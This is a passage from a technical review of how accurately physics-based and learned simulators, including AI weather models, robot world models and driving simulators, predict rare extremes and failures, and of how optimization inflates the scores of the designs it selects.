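Fitting a formula to the tail itself avoids some of this bias, but the tail contains few data. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, measured this difficulty by treating a fast climate simulator, PlaSim, as reality. They ran it for 50,000 summers to find out how often week-long heat waves of each intensity occurred. Then they fitted the standard statistical formula for extremes to 100 different sets of 400 summers. The range of the fits included the correct answers even for the rarest heat waves, but the fits varied so much from set to set that the researchers considered them unreliable.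 An engineer with only one set would not know whether the estimate was too high or too low.

### Learned models and missing extremes

Researchers usually train a world model or a weather model to minimize its average error over the training data. Extremes contribute little to that average, so training does little to improve predictions of them. Robot training data likewise contain few failures.

There are two separate problems, averaging and extrapolation, and the dispute over weather models depends largely on distinguishing them. Averaging is a problem because the single-number forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow has a 90% chance of reaching 35°C and a 10% chance of reaching 43°C, the best forecast by this measure is 35.8°C. If the temperature does reach 43°C, that forecast will be 7.2 degrees too low, even though the forecaster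 knew the exact probabilities. Extrapolation is a problem when a model has to make predictions for conditions unlike any in its training data. A model that predicts a whole distribution instead of a single number avoids the averaging problem, but it may still extrapolate badly.

Lancelin and colleagues also trained an AI emulator, a learned surrogate for PlaSim, on 100 years of its data. The emulator's short forecasts were good enough to identify which PlaSim runs were heading for a heat wave. But when they ran the emulator itself for 50,000 summers, it gave the wrong frequency even for heat waves that occur about once a decade. For France, it was right at a return period of about 2,000 years only because its curve crossed the correct one there, so a check at that point alone would have missed the error.

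### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting is a good test of these ideas because every forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather. Since 2022, learned models have rivaled the physics-based ones that meteorologists developed over half a century. Researchers train them mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Messori and colleagues report that one learned model, GraphCast, beat the high-resolution physics-based forecast (HRES) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures of accuracy.

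Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether this lead extends to unprecedented weather. They divided the land outside Antarctica into about 244,000 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted any later value beyond these as a record. In 2020, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are not independent, since one heat wave can break records in many neighboring cells.

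The main measure was root mean square error, the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and a second learned model, Fuxi, had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), but a third, Pangu-Weather, did not. All three had smaller wind speed errors than HRES. But HRES had the smallest error for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest for short forecasts and shrank beyond five days. Results for 2018 followed the same pattern.

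When records were broken, the learned models mostly underestimated how hot, cold or windy it would be, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the record was broken. They also forecast too few records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data. The physical equations in HRES have no such cap, and its error grew much less with the margin.

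The learned models also tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data. Engineers who compare several simulators should expect shared errors too. Three simulators fitted to the same ordinary stops may all predict that a brake is safe because they all lack data on unusual stops.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record was broken can reward bad forecasting. Someone who predicted a record every day would never miss one, and the score would ignore their false alarms on other days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Similarly, a brake simulator in which every stop ends in a collision would reproduce every real collision, and testing it only on real collisions would not reveal its false alarms.

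Zhang and colleagues checked for this in three ways. First, they reported errors over all days. These were similar in size for all the models, so HRES was not doing well on records simply by exaggerating every forecast. Second, they compared precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) with recall (the share of actual records that the model forecast). Shifting the forecasts up or down tends to raise one and lower the other, but HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall. Third, they selected cases by the forecasts instead of the outcomes, keeping only those in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast adapted for operational use predicted a record. This left far fewer cases, but HRES still had the smaller error.

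So HRES was not simply crying wolf. Whether the learned models had failed to extrapolate is less clear, because averaging produces a similar pattern. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that even a perfect forecast of the mean will be too low on days selected for being extreme, and by more as the selection becomes stricter. A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose that temperatures and forecasts both follow bell curves, and that the forecast is the true mean given everything known at the time. Let R² be the share of the variation in temperature that the forecast accounts for. On days when the temperature turns out to be x, the average shortfall is

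(1 − R²) × (x − average temperature).

With R² = 0.9, the forecast is 1 degree too low on days 10 degrees above average and 1.5 degrees too low on days 15 degrees above. The shortfall grows linearly, much as Zhang and colleagues found, although this forecaster has no difficulty extrapolating. Only a shortfall that grew by more than 1 − R² for each degree above average would suggest a cap.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison was between different kinds of forecast. The learned models estimate a mean, while HRES is a single physical run that can overshoot or undershoot. This is a fair description, but it cannot explain all of HRES's advantage. A run drawn at random from a perfect forecast distribution would be too low on record days by the same average amount as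 the distribution's mean, because it contains no additional information about the outcome.

Part of the explanation may be the data used as the truth. Zhang and colleagues scored the learned models against ERA5 but scored HRES against its own analysis, the estimate of current weather from which its forecasts start. This is standard practice, but heat and cold records selected from ERA5 were slightly milder in the HRES analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring all models against the same data. For forecasts two days ahead, the three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference. HRES did best when its own analysis was the reference, as it did when Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their test that scored every model against that analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors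 than the learned models with either reference. The evidence that learned models underestimate record winds is therefore stronger than the evidence on temperature.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

Newer learned models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts whose spread represents the uncertainty. If 6 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the forecast probability of a record is 12%. An ensemble suits a safety decision better than a single best guess, and it removes the averaging problem. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to extrapolate no better than earlier ones, because they learn from the same historical data.

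Wessel and colleagues tested two of them, GenCast and WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022 against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They scored every day, including those without a record, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating the chance of one. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to a similar level, but its Brier scores were still worse than those of the learned models.

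The learned models also did better than the physics-based model against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were still hotter than any member of the learned ensembles predicted, and more than 60% were hotter than any member of the physics-based ensemble predicted.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on heat, cold and wind as the threshold moved beyond the old record. They used the Brier score and a version of the continuous ranked probability score. The standard continuous ranked probability score compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome, while their version counts only the part beyond the threshold. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat by 18% to 34% at the old record and by 55% to 62% at a threshold two local standard deviations beyond it. On wind,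 one of the four was worse than the physics-based ensemble throughout, and two others lost their advantage at the most extreme thresholds in ten-day forecasts.

Much of the large improvement for extreme heat came from giving less probability to extremes that never occurred. Only 28 cases went that far beyond the old record, and on those the full forecast distribution of WeatherNext 2 scored 17.9% worse than that of the physics-based ensemble. Fewer false alarms are a real improvement for a city that has to open cooling centers, but a score that combines false alarms and misses could improve while the misses got worse.

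Both studies also found that the choice of reference data affects the ranking. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Differences between the datasets that are too small to matter on an ordinary day can determine whether a day counts as a record.

### Storms unlike those in the training data

Record-breaking values in a single grid cell do not test extrapolation cleanly, because a temperature that is new in one place may have occurred elsewhere in the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled what the training data contained. A gray swan is an event that is possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. According to the 2024 preprint of the same title, they trained separate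 versions of the learned model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Some versions had all the data, some had no tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 anywhere, and some lacked them only in the North Atlantic or only in the Western Pacific. They tested the versions on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

All versions were about equally accurate for global weather, but Sun and colleagues report that the model trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. Nobody could have detected the omission from the average score, because removing the most dangerous storms from the training data had hardly changed it. The brake simulator without ice had the same kind of gap, but here the researchers created the gap on purpose and could trace the failure to it.

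A model can also do poorly on storms that are rare for reasons other than their strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted the paths of tropical cyclones from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models did, but worse for the few that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

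Other results are more encouraging. Sun and colleagues found signs that FourCastNet could learn from strong storms in one region to forecast them in another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well. These results suggest that a learned model may be able to forecast an extreme that is new to a region if it resembles past extremes elsewhere. Similarly, a carmaker whose fleet has never driven on ice could benefit from another fleet's winter data, provided the two fleets' cars behave alike.

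*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) gives evidence that a learned rainfall generator, StormGen, can produce storms beyond its training range. The researchers withheld the 96 most extreme storm records, including Hurricane Harvey, from training, then gave StormGen the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one. It generated many storms in the excluded range of duration and intensity. This helps engineers who need severe storms for testing drainage systems, but it does not establish how often such storms occur, because the researchers chose the starting conditions and asked for an extreme.

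Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, ran the broadest of these tests on cyclones, using 178 storms from 2021 to 2023 and from 2025. They scored forecasts of a storm's position by how much probability the ensemble placed around its actual position. WeatherNext 2 did better than the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score this way, and GenCast did so on 78%. Both also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately than the physics-based ensemble.

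However, both models made the peak winds too weak, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The training data may be part of the reason. ERA5 understates the strongest winds in cyclones, and the models' storms remained close to ERA5 in intensity even after further training on better data. A learned simulator can inherit such a bias in the tail from its data, no matter how many extreme examples the data contain.

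The models did reproduce the tendency of cyclones with lower central pressure to have stronger wind. The rank correlation between pressure and wind was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data. This is the reverse of the ice and worn brakes example, where each frequency was right but the combination was wrong. The study included only storms known to have reached hurricane strength, so it could not measure how often the models predicted cyclones that never formed.

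### How far the results conflict

Most of these results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues measured the error of single-number forecasts on records, while Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues scored probabilities on all days. A model can forecast too low on record days and still come from a family whose probabilities score well across all days. Chalumeau and colleagues found both good positions and weak winds in the same forecasts. The disagreement is over the prediction that probabilistic models would share the weakness on records. The newer results count against that prediction for heat, although each of the two studies covers a single year. The concern remains for wind.

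Messori and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and reached a similar view. Learned models mostly do better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, physics-based models tend to do better on intensity, and results for extreme rainfall are mixed. They still judge physics-based models better on record-breaking events, but their formal comparison excluded preprints, including the newer tests of probabilistic models.

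An engineer cannot infer a simulator's accuracy in the tail from its average accuracy or its type, and has to test it separately. FourCastNet failed on strong cyclones while its global accuracy was unaffected, and the physics-based ensemble missed more heat records than the learned models it was compared with. This evidence does not show that simulators always fail in the tail, or that physical equations are always safer there than learned models.

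That test should also reflect what the decision-maker stands to lose. Messori and colleagues describe a study that compared HRES with a learned model by the economic value of their warnings. HRES caught more extremes and was worth more where protection was cheap compared with the damage, while the learned model gave fewer false alarms and was worth more where protection was expensive. For the brake, where a miss can mean a death, the test should count the real collisions and near-collisions that the simulator would have predicted as safe stops.

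## What robot and driving simulators have been shown to predict

Weather forecasters can check a simulator against reality every day, but robotics researchers have to stage their own tests. They usually run several policies many times each, both in the simulator and on a real robot, and compare the two sets of success rates. They can let the robot fail often because a mistake such as dropping an object does little harm.

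### How researchers score the agreement

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and close to 0 if there is no linear relationship. The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how badly the simulator misorders the policies. Let R_i be the real success rate of policy i. If the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order, the violation v(i, j) is the real difference between them, |R_i − R_j|. Otherwise it is 0. For n policies,

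MMRV = (1/n) × Σ_i max_j v(i, j).

Each policy contributes only its worst misordering, and confusing two nearly equal policies costs little.

Suppose policies A, B and C succeed in 80%, 60% and 50% of real attempts, and the simulator predicts 70%, 40% and 45%. It correctly ranks A first but swaps B and C, whose real success rates differ by 10 percentage points. The worst violation is 0 for A and 0.10 for B and C, so the MMRV, which is the mean of these, is 0.20/3, or about 0.067. The correlation between real and predicted success rates is 0.88.

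Both measures can be perfect while every predicted rate is wrong. Suppose three brakes fail in 2, 4 and 6 of every 10,000 emergency stops, and the simulator predicts a tenth of each figure. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, but all three brakes pass in the simulator even though their real failure rates exceed the authority's limit of 1 in 10,000.

The MMRV is also insensitive to rare failures because it weights each ranking mistake by the difference in success rates. If a simulator ranks a brake that fails in 1 of 1,000 stops above one that fails in 1 of 10,000, the MMRV for the pair is only 0.0009, even though the first brake fails ten times as often.

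### A video generator as a robot simulator

Veo is a Google DeepMind model that generates video from text. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) turned it into a world model by training it further on robot recordings. Given an image from each of a robot's four cameras and the poses the robot is about to adopt, the model generates what the cameras would see next. The policy then reacts to the generated images as it would to real ones.

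One study compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. The tests covered 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions contained typing errors or were in Spanish. Human judges marked each eight-second video as a success or a failure. The study used more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests in unfamiliar conditions. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

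For the unfamiliar conditions, the researchers used an image editor to add a colored cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or a new object to handle. They recreated the edited scenes for the real robot. For the policy that had done best in familiar conditions, the simulator predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the new object most. The real trials largely agreed with this ranking, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86 across the four kinds of novelty. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, since four pairs of unrelated numbers would reach 0.86 about 7% of the time. The predicted success rates were again too low.

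The researchers also used the simulator to look for dangerous robot behavior. A language model selected invented scenes that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request. In one, a user tells the robot to grab a red block quickly, and the robot's gripper touches a person's hand. In another, the robot closes a laptop with scissors still inside. When they rebuilt these scenes with real props, the robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

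This is falsification, for which a rough simulator can be good enough. The study does not report how often unsafe behavior occurred or how many predicted hazards failed to appear on the real robot. It also does not report the opposite test, checking whether the simulator reproduces hazards seen on a real robot, which is the only test that could reveal false confidence.

Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge that the model has difficulty simulating contact, especially with small objects, and that it sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere. They also say that generating consistent video for a minute or more is still an unsolved problem. Both limitations matter for safety because many injuries involve contact, and a hazard such as plastic left on a stove may take longer than eight seconds to develop.

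### High correlations from three other simulators

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept a conventional physics engine and made its images more realistic. A user films a room for a few minutes, and software turns the video into a three-dimensional scene in which a simulated robot can move objects. In six such scenes, the researchers ran each policy 20 times on a real arm and 50 times in the simulator. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene.

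They also tested easier ways to predict how well a policy will do. One was the mean squared error between the actions a policy chooses and those in recorded demonstrations, which predicted real performance poorly. Like a simulator's average error, this error can be small despite a critical mistake. A policy can match almost every recorded movement and still close its gripper at the wrong moment. LIBERO, an existing simulated benchmark, was little better as a predictor. Nearly all the policies succeeded in 90% to 95% of its tasks, although their performance on the real arm ranged from poor to good.

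Even with realistic images, PolaRiS results correlated too weakly with real ones to rank policies accurately until the researchers trained each policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Too much of this training weakened the correlation again. The extra training also changes the policy under test, which may be harmless when a laboratory compares prototypes but is awkward for an authority that has to approve one particular version of a brake. Jain and colleagues say that PolaRiS does not entirely replace real evaluation, partly because it covers rigid objects but not soft ones.

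*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a learned video model instead of a physics engine. It took starting images from RoboArena, a benchmark of general-purpose policies on real robot arms, and ran eight policies in generated video for 30 seconds at a time. Over 4,186 runs, the policies' scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard.

GPT-4o, a language model that can interpret images, produced these scores by grading each run from 0 to 5 for progress on the task. The researchers told it to give credit for progress made before the video model made an error, such as making an object vanish. When they replaced the grades with success or failure, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922. Partial credit helps to rank policies, but it would not help the authority, because a car that almost stops in time still hits the obstacle.

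A further experiment suggests that a high correlation may not require an accurate simulation of a particular place. Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images to put the robot in a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and six other settings where testing is difficult. The scores in these settings still had a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard. They see this as a sign that RoboWorld could evaluate policies before they are deployed in such places. But the correlation may only mean that better policies score better almost anywhere. The leaderboard contains no runs in mine tunnels, so it can't show whether the simulation of them was accurate.

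In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report similar agreement for a world model called HF-WM. They compared six policies in the same 90 real sessions, 540 runs in all, and used another language model, GPT-5, to judge the generated videos. The correlation was 0.983 and the MMRV was 0.002. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success. They also measured the error in the predicted success rates directly, and it averaged 2.41 percentage points. However, HF-WM received each policy's sequence of actions along with the first image, so the policies apparently did not have to react to generated images, which makes this test easier than those for Veo and RoboWorld.

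A simulator can also match the real success rate because its errors cancel out. If 45 of 90 real runs succeed, a simulator could predict success for ten of the runs that failed and failure for ten of the runs that succeeded. It would still predict 45 successes, but its predictions would be wrong for 20 of the 90 runs.

### Training data with too few failures

Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Tu and colleagues argue that a world model trained on them learns too little about what follows a mistimed grip or a misplaced hand, and so tends to generate a video resembling success even when the actions should lead to failure. They tested several models on 100 recordings from a standard dataset and 100 failed runs on real robots. They inferred the robot's actions from each generated video and compared them with the real ones to measure how closely the video followed the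 robot's commands. OSCAR, the best on this measure of the models compared with HF-WM, had an error of 0.445 on successes and 0.712 on failures, while HF-WM had errors of 0.328 and 0.336. Part of OSCAR's gap may be due to other differences between the two sets of recordings, which came from different sources.

To fix this, they alter the actions in successful recordings, for example by opening the gripper too early or shifting the hand. No video exists of the altered actions, so the world model generates several versions of what would have happened, and two automatic judges score them. One judge checks whether the robot moves as commanded, and the other checks for physical impossibilities such as floating objects. Training then favors the versions with higher scores. In one example, the generated video showed a cup hanging in the air after the gripper released it, but after this training the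 cup fell.

This step reduced the error on failures modestly, from 0.376 to 0.336, so HF-WM had most of its advantage over OSCAR before this step. The judges can tell whether a fall looks plausible, but not whether a loosely held cup would really have slipped.

Other researchers have measured directly how often world models show success where reality fails. *MiraBench* (2026) calls the tendency optimism bias and gives the example of a robot that fails to lift a milk carton. The world model's video shows a clean lift. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares world models with a conventional simulator, whose results it treats as the truth, over 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy. The baseline model's predictions followed the line

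predicted success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087.

The model's predicted success rate is nearly correct for a policy that always succeeds, but it is almost 9% for one that never succeeds, because the model simulates successful grasps that don't happen in reality. DreamTrue's own training method reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested world models on actions known to fail. Like Tu and colleagues, they altered the actions in successful demonstrations, but they also ran the altered actions in a conventional simulator or on a real arm to see what happened. A publicly released world model gave 79% of 484 failures from one set of simulated tasks a score above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for a predicted success. Given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher only about half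 the time, as expected by chance. After further training that included the executed failures, it scored 30% of failures as successes and ranked such pairs correctly about 74% of the time. Three more models trained with this method had higher rates of false success, up to 43%.

On the real arm, the task was to move a cup. The researchers compared the end of each generated video with recordings of a successful and a failed run. After further training on successes alone, the model generated an ending closer to the success for 27 of 30 failing action sequences, compared with 10 of 30 after training that included executed failures. The samples are small, and the researchers caused the failures on purpose, so these rates may not hold for mistakes that a policy makes by itself.

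A model can also become less optimistic without getting better at recognizing failure. On another set of tasks, the released model scored only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also scored almost every success as a failure. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting these false alarms alongside optimism. Their own method also produced more false alarms on the tasks with 484 failures, where the model scored 38% of successes as failures, compared with 31% after the same amount of further training on ordinary data.

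These results seem to conflict with the Veo study, in which predicted success rates were too low. But both errors can occur in one simulator. Suppose 60% of real runs succeed, flaws in the generated video spoil 40% of those, and the simulator turns half of the real failures into successes. It predicts a success rate of

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.56.

The simulator misses half of the real failures, so the authority could not treat it as cautious, even though it looks slightly pessimistic.

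### Ordinary traffic and crashes

Crashes are much rarer than dropped cups, so a driving simulator can look realistic and still get them completely wrong. Developers often judge simulated traffic by comparing its speeds, gaps and accelerations with recordings. Suppose drivers average 30 miles per hour and crash twice per million miles, and each crash lasts five seconds. Driving a million miles takes 120 million seconds, and the two crashes take up ten of them. Removing every crash from the simulator would change less than one ten-millionth of the simulated time, far too little to affect the comparison.

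Many driver models fitted to real traffic predict a vehicle's next acceleration and add random variation from a bell curve. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, checked the bell curve against recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. On average across the datasets, accelerations more than five standard deviations from the prediction were about 71,000 times as common as the bell curve implied. The researchers argue that such models drastically underestimate rare, dangerous driving, so traffic simulators built on them often fail to reproduce realistic crash rates.

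They replaced the bell curve with a curve that has a heavier tail. In their version, the probability of a deviation larger than σ standard deviations is

δ = (1 + σ/a)^(1/k),

where a is positive, k is negative, and both come from the data. When they used this curve in a traffic simulator, it produced crash rates consistent with real statistics without any later correction. For Waymo's automated cars, the fitted values (a = 4.111 and k = −0.230) put about 3% of accelerations beyond five standard deviations. That is suspiciously high, since no distribution can have more than 4% of its values beyond five of its own standard deviations. The standard deviations that the model predicted were therefore probably too small, and the shape of the bell curve was only part of the problem.

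*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a simulator with a separate mechanism for crashes. Standard models of following and lane changing produce no realistic crashes because they are meant for crash-free traffic. The researchers gave each simulated driver a probability of briefly overlooking other vehicles, traffic lights or signs. They then adjusted these probabilities until the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes matched Michigan records from 2016 to 2021.

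A later paper on the same approach, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), compares crashes in a simulated version of Mcity, a test facility in Ann Arbor, with Michigan records from the same years. It reports a close match as validation. But if the researchers had already adjusted the simulator to those records, the match mainly shows that the adjustment worked. Predicting another city's crash rate without further adjustment would be a much stronger test. The paper also says that there were no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds and waits at traffic lights, so the ordinary traffic, which is usually the part that gets checked, was left unchecked.

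The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains that the adjustment assumes crashes increase in proportion to the human error that causes them. That is reasonable when one mistake is enough to cause a crash. But if a crash requires two drivers to be inattentive at once, doubling the rate of inattention quadruples the number of crashes. Repeated adjustment can make up for this in Michigan, but an engineer who changed the rate of inattention to represent another place could get the wrong answer.

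The mix of crash types matters as well as the crash rate. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) points out that each crash in a set can be realistic while the set as a whole is unrepresentative. Its generator came closer to the real mix, as measured by total variation distance, but it was given that mix as an input. Even a perfect mix doesn't show how often crashes happen. *TeraSim* (2025) argues that simulators with a fixed list of scenarios can't estimate a crash rate because the list doesn't reflect how often each scenario occurs on the road.

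A simulator for an automatic braking system that uses a camera also has to reproduce the camera system's mistakes. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, argue that it can do this without photorealistic images. They trained a small model to predict when a real obstacle detector would miss a vehicle, based on the vehicle's type, position, orientation and how much of it was hidden. They used this model in place of the detector in simulated emergency stops. Ten thousand ordinary runs produced no collisions. By biasing the runs towards failures and correcting for the bias, they estimated a collision probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

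No road test could confirm a probability that small, and the estimate depends on what the model leaves out. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that weather, time of day and reflections also affect detection. If a low sun blinded the camera throughout 1 stop in 10,000, and each of those stops ended in a collision, the real probability would be 20 billion times their estimate.

### From tens of percent to 1 in 10,000

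Most of the robot studies concern policies that fail in tens of percent of attempts, and their results can't be extended to very rare failures. If Choromanski and colleagues had run 1,600 real trials of a single policy and seen no failures, they could only have concluded, by the rule of three, that it fails in fewer than about 1 in 530 attempts. HF-WM's average error of 2.41 percentage points is small for comparing policies that often fail, but it is 241 times the authority's limit. The success rates predicted by DreamTrue's improved model follow the line 1.032 × true success rate − 0.009, which is close to ideal over the range tested but gives an impossible 102.3% for a policy that never fails.

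Common and rare failures also tend to have different causes. A policy that often picks up the wrong object will do so within 20 runs, and a simulator that reproduces the mistake will agree well with the real results. Those 20 runs contain almost no information about a hazard that arises once in 10,000 runs. Researchers can use a few real trials to correct simulated rates statistically, but this is much harder when the failure is too rare to appear in those trials.

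Still, some decisions need only a ranking. A laboratory with eight versions of a policy and time to test two on a real robot must choose which two. The Veo results suggest that a simulator can help, and a poor choice would waste only some robot time. A ranking can also support an approval. If a brake already on the road is known to fail in 1 of 50,000 stops, and a new brake is at least as safe in the same conditions, then the new brake meets the limit even if the simulator's absolute figures are wrong.

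But the candidates have to be ranked by how often they cause the failure that matters. Suppose one robot drops 30% of the cups it handles and never touches anyone, while another drops 10% but strikes a person's hand once in 1,000 runs. Ranking them by success rate puts the more dangerous robot first. The simulator's errors also have to affect both candidates similarly. A simulator that doesn't model ice could rank a brake that stops slightly sooner on dry roads above one that is far safer on icy roads.

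## How optimization finds and exploits simulator errors

A laboratory that uses a simulator to pick two of eight policies for real trials is optimizing on a small scale. A carmaker might let an algorithm try thousands of combinations of brake timing and force. As an optimizer scores more candidates, simulator errors tend to account for more of the winning score.

### Why the best score is usually too good

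Suppose a carmaker has 1,000 brake designs, each of which fails in 1 of 1,000 stops, ten times the authority's limit. The simulator's estimates of the failure rate are too high about as often as they are too low, and the error varies from design to design. On a scale of powers of ten, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so an error of one standard deviation is a factor of about three.

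The carmaker keeps the design with the lowest estimated failure probability. Because all the designs are equally bad, the winner is simply the one with the most favorable error. The most extreme of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations from the center in the chosen direction. The winner's estimate is therefore typically about

10^(−3 − 3.24 × 0.5) ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁵,

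or 1 in 42,000. That is roughly a 40-fold understatement, and the authority would approve the brake.

The same simulator would rarely mislead an authority about a design chosen in advance. That design would pass only if the simulator's error were at least two standard deviations in its favor, which has a probability of 2.3%. But among 1,000 designs, about 23 will have an error that large, and the optimizer picks the one with the largest. No one has to intend this, because a carmaker that generated designs at random and kept the one with the best score would get the same result.

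With 10 designs the understatement is about 6-fold, with 100 it is 18-fold, and with a million it is 270-fold. The size of the errors matters more than the number of designs. Halving the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.25 would reduce the understatement for 1,000 designs from about 40-fold to 6.5-fold. These figures assume independent errors. A thousand slight variations on one brake would share most of their errors, so choosing among them would add less bias. The shared error would remain, however, as it does when a simulator leaves out ice for every design.

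*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that it applies to decisions in general. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option should on average turn out worse than its estimate. For three equally good options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the choice then depends more on those values and less on estimation error. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, these figures are 0.07 and 98%. They come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixes a simulation error in the original paper. The error had made the disappointment look too small, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a separation of one standard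 deviation.

A simulator with almost no average bias can still make the policy an optimizer picks look better than it is. The improved robot model in *DreamTrue* overstated success rates by only 0.42 percentage points on average, but its estimates were typically too high or too low by more than that, with an average error of 7.08 points. If errors of that size followed a bell curve, and an optimizer picked the highest-scoring of 24 policies that each actually succeeded half the time, that policy would look about 17 points better than it was.

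All 1,000 designs in the example are equally bad, so the harm comes from the authority's trust in the winner's score, not from the choice of design. But simulator errors can also lead to a bad choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. Suppose one of the 1,000 designs instead fails in only 1 of 20,000 stops and so meets the limit. It would get the best score only about 28% of the time. In the other 72% of cases, the optimizer would reject the only acceptable brake in favor of one that fails 20 times as often.

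### Simulation optimization bias

Robotics researchers often train a policy in many versions of a simulator, each with different masses, friction and delays, because they don't know the real values. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, define simulation optimization bias for this kind of training. Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over all possible versions, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average over n versions drawn at random. The bias is

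b = E[ max_θ Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max_θ J(θ).

The first term is the winner's expected score on the versions used to choose it. The second is the best average score any policy can achieve over all versions.

The bias is never negative. For any policy θ, the winner scores at least as well as θ on every draw of n versions, or it would not have won. The winner's expected score is therefore at least the expected score of θ, which is J(θ). This holds for every policy, including the one with the highest J, so the first term can't be smaller than the second. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which applies because taking a maximum is a convex operation. Under that inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average.

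The inequality allows the bias to be zero, for example when one policy is best in every version, although Muratore and colleagues describe it as always positive. The chosen policy's score exceeds its true average by at least b on average, because that true average can't exceed the best policy's.

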